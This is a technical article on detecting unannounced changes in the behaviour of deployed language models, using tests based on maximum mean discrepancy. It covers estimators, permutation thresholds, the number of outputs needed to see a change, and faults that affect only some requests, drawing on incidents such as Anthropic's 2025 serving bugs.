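# Detecting drift in deployed AI models with subsampled maximum mean discrepancy

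## What does MMD measure when a model's behaviour changes?

Behavioural drift is a change over time in the outputs of a deployed AI model, whatever its cause. The company running the model may have retrained it, rewritten the standing instructions that precede every conversation (the system prompt), stored its weights at lower numerical precision to save money (quantization), or introduced a bug in the software that serves it. Users rarely learn of these changes and have only the outputs to go by. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, two different replies to the same question do not show that the model has changed. Detecting drift therefore requires a statistical test of whether a single unchanged process could plausibly have produced both a batch of earlier outputs and a batch of recent ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between probability distributions,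 suits this comparison. A full calculation compares every output with every other one, which takes a lot of computation when monitoring is continuous. This motivates estimates that use only a subsample of the comparisons.

### Changes that nobody announced

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed the problem to three separate bugs in the serving infrastructure. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The second bug occasionally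 gave a high probability to tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text) that didn't fit the context, so an English question could get a reply containing Thai characters. The third, in a compiler, sometimes excluded the most probable token.

Thirty days passed between the first bug and its initial fix. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the damage, in part because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. At first, the company also could not tell the complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback.

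The chatbot Grok, which xAI runs on the social network X, changed more abruptly. According to xAI's account, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", even in reply to unrelated questions, such as one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics. xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its code review for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had already blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) noted.

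In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another month of complaints to three changes in its products. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning; a bug had deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive; and a new line in the system prompt had capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the new line, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. Anthropic didn't report the share of requests affected, so it can't be compared with the 16% of the year before. The API, through which outside software calls the model, was unaffected, so a monitor that sent its questions there would have found no change while users of the product were dealing with a worse assistant.

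Public notices are often less informative than these. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice of 27 October, initially listed three affected API components but gave no cause. "Degraded performance" may equally mean slow replies, failed replies or replies with different content.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common silent changes are. The researchers queried 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider through an API) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which users might reasonably expect to be stable because the weights are public. None of the 37 has been confirmed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two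 did not reply and two would not share details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

### The two-sample question

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization, prompt changes, compiler optimisations, the choice of graphics processor and routing errors as causes of changes in a model's behaviour. All of them alter the probabilities of outputs, so a monitor that works from outputs can treat them alike.

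Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem its present form in an audit that found 11 of 31 commercial endpoints departing from the published weights. Let π(u) be the probability that the monitor sends prompt u, and let P(v | u) be the probability that the model answers u with output v, under stated sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The output distribution is the joint distribution of prompt and output, π(u)P(v | u). Write Q for the model's probabilities in the recent period. The null hypothesis is that nothing changed:

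$$\pi(u)\,P(v \mid u) = \pi(u)\,Q(v \mid u) \quad \text{for every prompt } u \text{ and output } v.$$

The monitor has only a sample of reference outputs and a sample of recent ones, not P and Q themselves, and must decide from these samples whether the hypothesis is still tenable. The definition includes the prompts because a change in their distribution, π, can also make P and Q differ. If the monitor sends the same probe prompts in both periods, π stays fixed, and any difference between P and Q must come from the model or the system serving it. With live traffic, π can change even when the model and the serving system do not.

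This requires more than a benchmark does. Many outside audits turn off random sampling and score short answers, so they effectively compare only the peaks of the two distributions, even though most users do sample. But comparing the probability of every possible output is infeasible. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows more than 10²⁵⁵ different 50-token outputs, so a few hundred samples may not contain any exact repeats.

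### From a kernel to a distance

Replacing equality with similarity avoids this problem. Below, x is an observation (an output together with its prompt) from the reference period, y is one from the recent period, and x′ and y′ are independent second draws from the same two periods, respectively.

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two observations are. It has to be symmetric and positive definite, meaning that for any finite list of observations and any real weights c₁, c₂, …, the double sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. The condition looks like a technicality, but the rest depends on it. As Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, explain, positive definiteness guarantees a feature map φ, which turns each observation into a vector in some feature space, such that the kernel is the inner product of two such vectors:

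$$k(x, y) = \langle \varphi(x), \varphi(y) \rangle.$$

The feature space may have infinitely many dimensions, but the calculations need only k, not an explicit form of φ.

The kernel mean embedding of a distribution is its average feature vector, μ_P = E[φ(x)] for the reference period and μ_Q = E[φ(y)] for the recent one. Each distribution thereby becomes a single point in the feature space, and MMD is the distance between the two points:

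$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert.$$

To get from here to something computable, square the distance and expand it as one would for ordinary vectors. The inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, so each term turns into an average kernel value:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \langle \mu_P, \mu_P \rangle + \langle \mu_Q, \mu_Q \rangle - 2\langle \mu_P, \mu_Q \rangle = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y).$$

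This formula comes from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), the standard reference for the method. It uses three average similarities: among reference outputs, among recent outputs, and between the two periods. If the model has not changed, outputs from different periods are as similar as outputs from the same period, and the terms cancel.

Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests before a change and 15% after it, and the monitor records only whether each output is a refusal. The kernel is 1 when two outputs have the same label and 0 otherwise. Two reference outputs then have the same label with probability 0.10² + 0.90² = 0.82, two recent outputs with probability 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, and one reference and one recent output with probability 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.78. Squared MMD is 0.82 + 0.745 − 2 × 0.78 = 0.005, and MMD is about 0.071. The feature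 map gives the same answer more directly. It sends a refusal to (1, 0) and any other output to (0, 1), so the mean embeddings are (0.10, 0.90) and (0.15, 0.85), and squared MMD is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

The word "maximum" in the name comes from a second, equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest gap between a function's averages over the two distributions, among all functions in the feature space with norm at most 1. Gretton and colleagues call the function that attains this maximum the witness function. Its value at an output t is proportional to E k(x, t) − E k(y, t), so it is positive for outputs that were more typical before the change and negative for those more typical after it. In the refusal example, it is about −0.71 for a refusal and +0.71 for an answer. Its average is 0.566 before the change and 0.495 after, which again gives a gap of 0.071. An engineer investigating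 an alarm may find the witness function more useful than the distance, because it ranks the outputs by how much more typical they were of one period than the other.

One limitation of this kernel is that a rise in refusals from 50% to 55% has the same MMD as a rise from 0.1% to 5.1%, which most people would consider a far bigger change. Pearson's chi-squared statistic divides each squared difference by the probability expected for that outcome, so it gives more weight to changes in rare outcomes. Gretton and colleagues acknowledge that it is the optimal choice for checking a finite set of categories against known probabilities, but leave open whether something similar holds for comparing two samples.

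Averages of feature vectors mix linearly, and this has a direct bearing on bugs like Anthropic's. Suppose a faulty server with output distribution R handles a random fraction ε of requests, while the rest go through as before. The new mean embedding is (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_R, and so

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{MMD}(P, R).$$

When the fault affects 16% of requests, MMD is 16% of what it would be if every request were affected, and squared MMD is 2.6% of its full value. At the initial 0.8%, squared MMD is less than one part in 15,000 of its full value. A monitor comparing overall outputs would have had a reasonable chance of detecting the fault in the worst hours and very little chance in the first three weeks, however obvious the individual failures were.

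### What a zero distance guarantees

If P = Q, then MMD is zero for every kernel, but whether the converse holds depends on the kernel. A degree-two polynomial kernel compares only means, variances and covariances, so its MMD is zero for any two distributions that agree on those, even if one has much heavier tails. With a characteristic kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic for vectors of real numbers. Kernels for text are harder, and the one Gao and colleagues found most effective is not characteristic.

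A characteristic kernel guarantees that MMD is above zero whenever the model's true output distribution changes, but in practice we can only estimate MMD from samples of outputs. The guarantee does not set a minimum value, so a real change can produce an MMD too small to detect with any practical number of outputs.

### Estimating MMD from samples

With m reference outputs and n recent ones, the obvious estimate of squared MMD replaces each expectation by an average over all pairs in the samples:

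$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_b = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).$$

This is the biased estimator. Its first two sums include each output's similarity with itself, which is usually the highest value the kernel can take, and that pushes the estimate upwards. The unbiased estimator leaves those terms out. Let A_x be the average similarity over the m(m − 1) pairs of different reference outputs, A_y the average over the n(n − 1) pairs of different recent outputs, and A_xy the average over all mn pairs with one output from each period. Then

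$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u = A_x + A_y - 2A_{xy}.$$

It is right on average, at the price of sometimes being negative. Both take time proportional to (m + n)².

The biased and unbiased estimates of squared MMD can differ substantially. Suppose the monitor collects 100 outputs from each period and finds 10 refusals in the first and 15 in the second. The biased estimate is 0.005 and the unbiased one is 0.0006. With 10 refusals in both samples, the biased estimate is zero and the unbiased one is −0.0036. If the true refusal rate stays at 10%, the biased estimate still averages 0.0036 over repeated samples of this size, not far below the 0.005 that corresponds to a real five-percentage-point rise. A biased estimate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what values to expect when nothing has changed.

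Published values also need care because some papers use the name MMD for the squared distance. Gao and colleagues do this, and they also state that their quantity obeys the triangle inequality, which holds only for the unsquared distance. For example, suppose a model's refusal rate rises from 10% to 15% and then to 20%. The squared distance is 0.005 for each step but 0.02 for the whole change, which is twice the sum of the steps. The unsquared distances are 0.071 for each step and 0.141 for the whole change, which equals the sum of the steps apart from rounding. Gao and colleagues also use kernels that are zero for outputs to different prompts, and they equate the joint quantity with the average of the per-prompt values. With 25 equally likely prompts, the joint quantity is one twenty-fifth of that average, because two random observations share a prompt only one time in 25. This constant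 factor doesn't change whether a test raises an alarm, but it does affect comparisons of distances across papers. From here on, MMD always means the unsquared distance.

### Setting the alarm by shuffling

A test raises an alarm when the MMD estimate exceeds a threshold. Its level is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, and its power is the probability of an alarm when something has. Whoever monitors the model chooses the level, often 5% or 1%. For a given level, power depends on the size of the change, the kernel and the number of outputs.

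The threshold has to reflect how much the estimate varies by chance. One way to find out, which Gao and colleagues used for most of their experiments, is to draw many fresh pairs of samples from the reference model and compute the statistic on each pair. That works for an open-weight model running on one's own machine. It is no help when the reference is last month's version of somebody else's endpoint, which no longer answers queries. The permutation test needs only the outputs already in hand:

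1. Compute the MMD estimate from the m reference outputs and the n recent ones.
2. Pool all m + n outputs, shuffle them, call the first m "reference" and the remaining n "recent", and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat the shuffle M times, for example 999, and count how many shuffled estimates are at least as large as the original. Call the count c.
4. Compute the p-value, p = (1 + c)/(1 + M), and raise an alarm if p is at most the chosen level.

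This gives the right level because the pooled outputs are exchangeable when P = Q, meaning that every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution always have this property. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out the argument in full. Given which outputs are in the pool, every order is equally likely, so the true order is just one more random shuffle. With 999 shuffles and no ties, the original estimate is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, and it lands in the top 50 with probability exactly 5%. The argument holds for any kernel, output length and sample size.

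Ties can only lower the test's false-alarm rate below the chosen level. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) proves that a random decision at the boundary restores the exact level if the test enumerates all the permutations.

The 1 in the formula for p represents the original ordering. Gao and colleagues, and Chauvin and colleagues in their 2025 paper, compute the plain proportion c/M instead. The difference is negligible at a level of 5%, but with 1,000 shuffles, c/M is zero in about one of every 1,001 tests of an unchanged model. A monitor set to a level of 0.0001 to keep false alarms rare would therefore raise about ten times as many as planned.

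*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the test becomes invalid if it samples only balanced shuffles, in which each new group takes half its members from each period, because these shuffles don't form an algebraic group, as the argument for validity requires. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) fixes this by composing every shuffle with the inverse of one extra random shuffle. Shuffling only within prompts keeps the test valid, and is necessary when the monitor sends each probe prompt a fixed number of times, because only outputs to the same prompt are then exchangeable with each other.

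The choice of estimator does not affect the test result when the two samples are the same size. The sum of similarities over the whole pool is the same for every shuffle, so both estimators rise exactly when the cross-period similarity falls, and they rank the shuffles in the same order. The biased estimator's upward bias raises the shuffled values as much as the original.

Gretton and colleagues also derive thresholds that require no shuffling. For two samples of m outputs and a kernel with values between 0 and K, a test at level α can raise an alarm when the biased estimate of MMD reaches

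$$\sqrt{2K/m}\,\left(1 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}\right).$$

This holds for any distribution, but that generality requires a high threshold. For the refusal example with 100 outputs per period and a significance level of 5%, the threshold is about 0.49, which corresponds to a gap of 35 percentage points between the refusal rates. The permutation test needs a gap of only 11 points, since with 25 refusals across the two samples, it raises an alarm once the split is 7 and 18. But it would still miss the example's rise from 10% to 15% most of the time with 100 outputs from each period. When the counts are 10 and 15, about 39% of shuffles produce a gap at least as large.

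## How many outputs are needed to see a change of a given size?

With 100 outputs from each period, a permutation test usually misses a rise in refusals from 10% to 15%. With about 680 from each, it detects the rise four times out of five. Larger samples help because they reduce sampling error, the variation in an MMD estimate that comes from which outputs the model happened to produce. Sampling error remains even when every pair of outputs is compared, and estimates that skip most pairs to save compute add further error. All the calculations here assume that every pair is compared and that outputs are independent.

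### The apparent distance when nothing has changed

Suppose the kernel gives every output a similarity of 1 with itself, as Gaussian and Laplace kernels do, and two independent outputs of the unchanged model have an average similarity of s. The monitor collects n outputs from each period. Among the n² pairs within the reference sample, n consist of an output and itself and contribute 1 each, while the other n(n − 1) contribute s on average. The same goes for the recent sample, and pairs across the two samples average s. The biased estimate of squared MMD therefore has the expected value

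$$2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)s\right] - 2s = \frac{2}{n}(1 - s).$$

With n = 250 and s = 0.6, this is 0.0032, which corresponds to an MMD of about 0.057. A dashboard that plotted the biased estimate every day would therefore show an MMD of roughly 0.057 even if the model never changed. If the team halved the number of daily outputs, the plotted value would rise to 0.08 without any change in the model.

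The unbiased estimator removes this offset, so its values average zero for an unchanged model. They still scatter around zero, and the width of that scatter determines which changes a test can detect.

### Why the noise shrinks at two speeds

Write d for the true difference between the two mean embeddings and e for the sampling error in the measured difference. The length of e is typically of order 1/√n, as with any average of n independent observations. The squared length of what the monitor actually measures is

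$$\lVert d + e \rVert^2 = \lVert d \rVert^2 + 2\langle d, e \rangle + \lVert e \rVert^2.$$

If the model has not changed, d is zero and only the last term remains. This term is of order 1/n, and the unbiased estimator subtracts its average, which leaves fluctuations of the same order. If the model has changed by a fixed amount, the middle term is of order MMD/√n, which is much larger than the last term when n is large. An estimate of squared MMD therefore fluctuates much less when the model has not changed.

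Sutherland (2019), in *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators*, gives the exact variance for a nearly identical estimator, which omits the n terms k(xᵢ, yᵢ):

$$V_n = \frac{4(n-2)}{n(n-1)}\,\zeta_1 + \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\,\zeta_2.$$

Here ζ₁ is the variance of the unnormalised witness function, E k(x, t) − E k(y, t), over reference outputs plus its variance over recent outputs. When nothing has changed, this function is zero everywhere, so ζ₁ is zero. The quantity ζ₂ is the variance of k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y) for randomly drawn outputs, and it remains positive even then.

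For the rise in refusals from 10% to 15%, ζ₁ is about 0.0022 and ζ₂ about 0.19. With 100 outputs per period, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.011, more than twice the true squared MMD of 0.005. If the refusal rate stays at 10%, the standard deviation is 0.005, so an unchanged model often produces an estimate of 0.005 or higher. With 680 outputs per period, the standard deviation is 0.0037 for the changed model and 0.0007 for the unchanged one.

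Some earlier work left the ζ₂ term out of the variance, and Sutherland warns that doing so may reduce accuracy in small samples. In this example, the term accounts for 31% of the variance at n = 100. It accounts for all of the variance when the model has not changed.

The estimates for an unchanged model do not follow a bell curve either. Gretton and colleagues derived their large-sample distribution, which for equal sample sizes simplifies to

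$$n\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u \;\to\; 2\sum_{l} \lambda_l\,(z_l^2 - 1),$$

where the z's are independent standard normal variables. Each λ is the variance of the feature vectors along one direction of the feature space, and together they add up to 1 − s. The distribution has a long right tail, which matters because alarms come from that tail. The refusal kernel has only one direction, with λ = 0.18, and 5% of estimates from an unchanged model exceed about 1.02/n.

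### From noise to power

When the model has changed by a fixed amount and n is large, the unbiased estimate does follow a bell curve, centred on the true squared MMD. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, turned this into a formula for power with equal sample sizes:

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V_n}} - \frac{c_\alpha}{n\sqrt{V_n}}\right).$$

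Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and c_α/n is the alarm threshold at level α. Because √V_n falls as 1/√n, the first term grows in proportion to √n, while the second, which is subtracted to account for the threshold, shrinks as 1/√n.

The refusal example offers a way to check the formula, since statisticians have a standard calculation for comparing two proportions. At a level of 5% and a power of 80%, it gives

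$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

outputs per period. At that n, the MMD formula gives a power of just over 80%. The agreement is no accident. With a kernel that only checks whether two outputs have the same label, the biased estimate of squared MMD is exactly twice the squared difference between the two observed refusal rates, so the MMD test and the two-proportion test rank the shuffles identically. At n = 100 the approximations separate: the MMD formula gives a power of 25% and the two-proportion calculation 19%. The MMD formula is too optimistic there because the estimates are still skewed.

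The formula implies that the number of outputs needed is roughly proportional to 1/MMD². Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 12.5% takes about 2,500 outputs per period. That is a little less than four times the number needed to detect a rise from 10% to 15%, which is twice as large, because refusals vary less at a 12.5% rate than at a 15% rate.

The number of outputs needed also depends on how common the behaviour was before the change. Detecting a rise in refusal rate from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 outputs per period, while detecting a rise from 0.1% to 5.1%, which has the same MMD, takes about 160. When a model refuses half the time, its measured refusal rate varies more from sample to sample. Shuffling the outputs reproduces this variation, which raises the test's threshold. The test therefore partly accounts for how rare the behaviour was, which the MMD doesn't measure.

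Stricter requirements increase the number of outputs needed only moderately. In the refusal example, raising the power from 80% to 95% increases it from 680 per period to about 1,130. Keeping the power at 80% but lowering the significance level from 5% to 0.01%, which makes false alarms 500 times rarer, increases it to about 1,960. A monitor that tests every hour needs a significance level about that low, or a threshold designed for testing that continues indefinitely.

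### A limit on every test

For the hardest changes of a given MMD, no other statistic could find the change with far fewer outputs than the MMD test needs. Kim and Schrab (2023) show this in *Differentially Private Permutation Tests*, which studies tests that protect the privacy of people in the data. Their results also apply to the ordinary MMD test because it is a limiting case of theirs.

Let β be the probability of missing a change and n the size of the smaller sample. Kim and Schrab proved that for a bounded kernel and samples of comparable size, the MMD permutation test detects every change, with probability at least 1 − β, once its MMD exceeds a constant times

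$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{\ln(1/\alpha),\ \ln(1/\beta)\}}{n}}.$$

The test needs at least (6/α) ln(2/β) random shuffles for this guarantee, or 277 at a level of 5% and a power of 80%, so the usual 999 are enough. Conversely, no test of level α, whatever statistic it uses, can detect every change whose MMD is below a smaller constant times √(ln(1/(α + β))/n). This limit assumes that α and β are both below 1/5, that outputs are vectors of real numbers, and that the kernel depends only on x − y and is not constant.

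If the frequency of a behaviour rises from 50% by a small amount δ, the squared MMD is 2δ². The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence that one output gives for the new frequency over the old, is also about 2δ². The total evidence from n recent outputs is therefore about n × MMD², and if this is small, no analysis can reliably separate the two cases. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) uses an inequality of this type, due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam: if the total divergence is at most a, any rule for choosing between the two cases has an error probability of at least (1 − √(a/2))/2 in at least one of them. With an MMD of 0.1 and 50 recent outputs, a is about 0.5 and the error probability is at least about 25%, even for a monitor that knows the old frequency exactly.

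Kim and Schrab's converse applies to vectors of real numbers, so it does not directly cover text from language models. Results on estimation help extend it to text. Tolstikhin and colleagues proved in *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2016) that no method can estimate a mean embedding with an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), again for vectors of real numbers and kernels that depend on x − y. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues extended the limit to very general spaces, showing that for any characteristic kernel, the worst-case error in estimating MMD from m and n outputs is at least of order m^(−1/2) + n^(−1/2).

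Their theorem is about estimation, but one of the two cases in its proof is "no change", so the same argument also sets a limit for tests. The theorem assumes a characteristic kernel, so it doesn't formally cover the kernel that Gao and colleagues found most effective for text, which isn't characteristic. But the proof uses that assumption only to ensure that the change it constructs is detectable with the kernel, so there is little reason to expect such kernels to be exempt from the limit.

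The limit rules out a test that detects every change below a certain MMD. Particular changes can be much easier to detect, such as a new behaviour that the old model never showed. Without a minimum MMD, no number of outputs is enough to detect every change. Gretton and colleagues give an example that applies well to deployed models. Suppose a provider stops running the model and answers from a bank of 10,000 replies that the model generated beforehand. A sample of 100 outputs will contain no repeats about 61% of the time (the paper's figure of more than 63% is slightly too high), and it is then indistinguishable from 100 fresh outputs. With s = 0.6, the MMD between the model and the bank is only about 0.006. Whoever runs the monitor therefore has to decide how large a change matters before choosing n.

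### Sample sizes for three distances

The table shows how many outputs are needed per period to detect three values of MMD. It assumes a significance level of 5%, a power of 80%, equal sample sizes, and a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and k(x, x) = 1. The middle columns apply the two-proportion calculation to a yes/no behaviour, such as refusing. The last column combines Gretton and colleagues' distribution-free threshold with their bound on the error of the biased estimate, which gives about 142/MMD² outputs per period.

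| MMD | Rise in a yes/no behaviour | Outputs per period, starting from 10% | Outputs per period, starting from 50% | Outputs per period, guaranteed for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 points | 56 | 82 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 7 points | 370 | 780 | 14,000 |
| 0.03 | 2 points | 3,400 | 8,700 | 158,000 |

The guaranteed figures are about 18 to 20 times those for a behaviour that starts at 50%. They hold for every possible pair of output distributions and rest on loose inequalities, so the 50% column is a more sensible basis for planning. With a kernel on this scale, two feature vectors are at most √2 apart, so the variance along any direction is at most 0.5, and a behaviour that occurs half the time reaches that maximum.

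With many text kernels, the test will need fewer outputs than this, because replies differ from one another in many ways at once. For s = 0.6 and an MMD of 0.1, the test needs about 630 outputs per period if all the variation lies along one direction of the feature space, but a chi-squared calculation gives about 130 if the variation is spread evenly over ten directions. The average size of the noise is the same in both cases, but a sum of ten small squared errors is more predictable than one large squared error, so the threshold can be closer to the average.

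The meaning of an MMD of 0.1 also depends on the kernel. Replacing a kernel k with 0.9 + 0.1k divides every MMD by √10, so 0.3 becomes 0.095. The new kernel is still positive definite and still gives each output a similarity of 1 with itself. The permutation test gives the same results, because the observed and shuffled estimates of squared MMD all shrink by the same factor. But someone reading the table would plan for more than 800 outputs when 82 are enough. A very wide Gaussian kernel has a similar effect, because it makes all outputs look alike and moves s towards 1. An MMD is only informative relative to the noise, so a team planning a monitor should measure both on its own outputs. It can measure the noise by, for example, splitting one day's reference outputs in half and comparing the halves.

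### Faults that affect only some requests

When a faulty server handles only a fraction ε of requests, MMD is ε times its value when every request is affected, so the number of outputs needed to detect the fault grows as 1/ε². Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its peak in August 2025. A monitor comparing overall outputs would have needed about 39 times as many outputs at the peak as for a fault that affected every request, and more than 15,000 times as many at the start.

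Suppose the MMD between the faulty server's outputs and the normal server's is 0.3. By the cautious 50% column, detecting a complete switch to the faulty server takes about 80 outputs per period. If only 16% of requests go to the faulty server, it takes about 3,400, and at 0.8% it takes about 1.4 million. A company could collect that many by sampling its live traffic, but an outside monitor that pays for each probe prompt almost certainly could not.

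*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2023) confirms the scaling with a limit theorem for mixtures in which the faulty share shrinks as h/√N, where N is the total number of outputs in both samples. As N grows, the power of the MMD test converges to a value that depends on h and approaches 1 for large h. The test will eventually miss a faulty share that shrinks faster than 1/√N. The theorem assumes that outputs are real-valued vectors with a probability density, and that the faulty server produces only outputs that the normal one could have produced.

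The second assumption behind the 1/ε² rule is that ordinary outputs already vary in the direction of the change, so the noise stays the same as ε shrinks. This can fail when a kernel is designed to detect a specific fault. For example, one of Anthropic's other bugs put Thai characters into replies to English questions. If a kernel registered only whether a reply contained Thai characters, and normal replies never did, the noise would shrink along with ε, and the number of outputs needed would grow only as 1/ε. About 1,000 outputs per period would then be enough even if only 0.8% of replies were affected. Detecting a rare fault therefore takes many outputs mainly when its form isn't known in advance.

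Pooling outputs over a longer period makes a lasting change easier to detect but a brief one harder. If 16% of requests go wrong for one hour and the monitor pools a full day of outputs, the affected share ε falls to 0.7%. The pooled sample is 24 times as large as the hour's sample, but the test needs 24² = 576 times as many outputs as it would at 16%.

All of this assumes that each request has the same chance of reaching the faulty server. If routing depends on the account or region, a monitor that sends all its prompts from one account might reach the faulty server on every request or never.

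### A large reference helps only so much

The reference sample is often the easier one to enlarge. A team can collect 10,000 outputs on the day it approves a model and compare each day's 250 with them. For m reference and n recent outputs, Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's variance formula implies that the noise in the unbiased estimate for an unchanged model is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

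Comparing n = 250 recent outputs with a reference of 1,000 is as noisy as comparing two samples of 400. A reference of 10,000 is equivalent to two samples of 488, and an infinite reference to two samples of 500. Enlarging the reference from 250 outputs therefore reduces the smallest detectable MMD by a factor of at most about √2.

In the refusal example, detecting the change takes about 680 recent outputs when the reference sample is the same size as the recent one. It takes about 350 when the reference sample is ten times as large, and knowing the old refusal rate exactly would lower that only to about 320. The first few thousand reference outputs therefore provide nearly all of the possible reduction.

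The general limit has the same form. *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) restates it: the smallest MMD that a test can reliably detect scales as min(m, n)^(−1/2), so the rate depends only on the size of the smaller sample. Kim and Schrab's matching guarantee for the MMD test requires the ratio of the two sample sizes to stay bounded. They can drop this requirement, but the required sample size then grows much faster as the level is lowered, and they do not know whether this is avoidable. This matters most for a monitor that combines a very large reference sample with a very low false-alarm rate.

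A large reference also helps when the team reuses it. If 250 stored outputs contain 12% refusals from a model whose true rate is 10%, every later comparison starts with the same two-point error, and the resulting false alarms will tend to come in runs. With 10,000 stored outputs, an error of that size is practically impossible. Once the reference is that large, detecting smaller changes requires a larger number of recent outputs, and the team must either pay for them or wait for them while the changed model stays in use.

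## What accuracy is lost when MMD is computed from a subsample?

A monitor that sends probe prompts need not lose any accuracy, because computing MMD on the full sample takes little compute. With 250 outputs from each period, the biased estimate uses 500² = 250,000 similarities. Choi and Kim (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, timed the full calculation on one-dimensional data at 0.009 seconds for two samples of 250 and 0.041 seconds for two samples of 500. Similarities between text embeddings (long vectors of numbers that represent a text) take more compute, but still far less than generating 250 replies. A permutation test reuses the same similarities for every shuffle.

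With live traffic, however, a company that compares a million outputs a day with a million reference outputs must compute 4 × 10¹² similarities, or 2 × 10¹² if it computes each pair only once. At the speed Choi and Kim measured, a single evaluation would take about 46 hours, before any shuffling.

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to use a small random sample of the traffic. For a behaviour that starts at 50%, about 780 outputs per period are enough to detect an MMD of 0.1, so a company interested only in changes of that size has no computing problem either. The reason to use all million outputs is to detect much smaller changes. At a level of 5% and a power of 80%, the full test on a million outputs per period detects an MMD of about 0.0028, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 50.2%. Faults that affect few requests cause changes this small. In the earlier example, a faulty server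 that handles 0.8% of requests produces an overall MMD of 0.0024. An estimate that requires less computation should therefore be judged by how much of the range between 0.1 and 0.003 it can still detect.

### Comparing only some pairs

Number the outputs in each period from 1 to n, and for two different numbers i and j compute

$$h_{ij} = \big[k(x_i, x_j) - k(x_i, y_j)\big] + \big[k(y_i, y_j) - k(y_i, x_j)\big].$$

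This is one comparison. It uses four similarities, and its expected value is the squared MMD. Averaging all n(n − 1)/2 comparisons gives an estimate nearly identical to the full unbiased estimate. Estimators that need less computation average fewer comparisons.

The linear-time estimator, which Gretton and colleagues introduced, compares output 1 with output 2, output 3 with output 4, and so on. It uses each output once and makes n/2 comparisons. The block estimator, from Zaremba and colleagues' *B-tests* (2013), splits the data into blocks of B outputs from each period, makes every comparison within each block, and averages the results. *Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures* (Chwialkowski and colleagues, 2015) notes that blocks of two give the linear-time estimator and a single block of n gives the full one. An incomplete U-statistic is more general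 and averages any chosen set of L comparisons. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) traces the idea to a 1976 paper by Blom. It distinguishes an incomplete U-statistic from a complete statistic on a subsample, which discards some outputs and makes every comparison among the rest.

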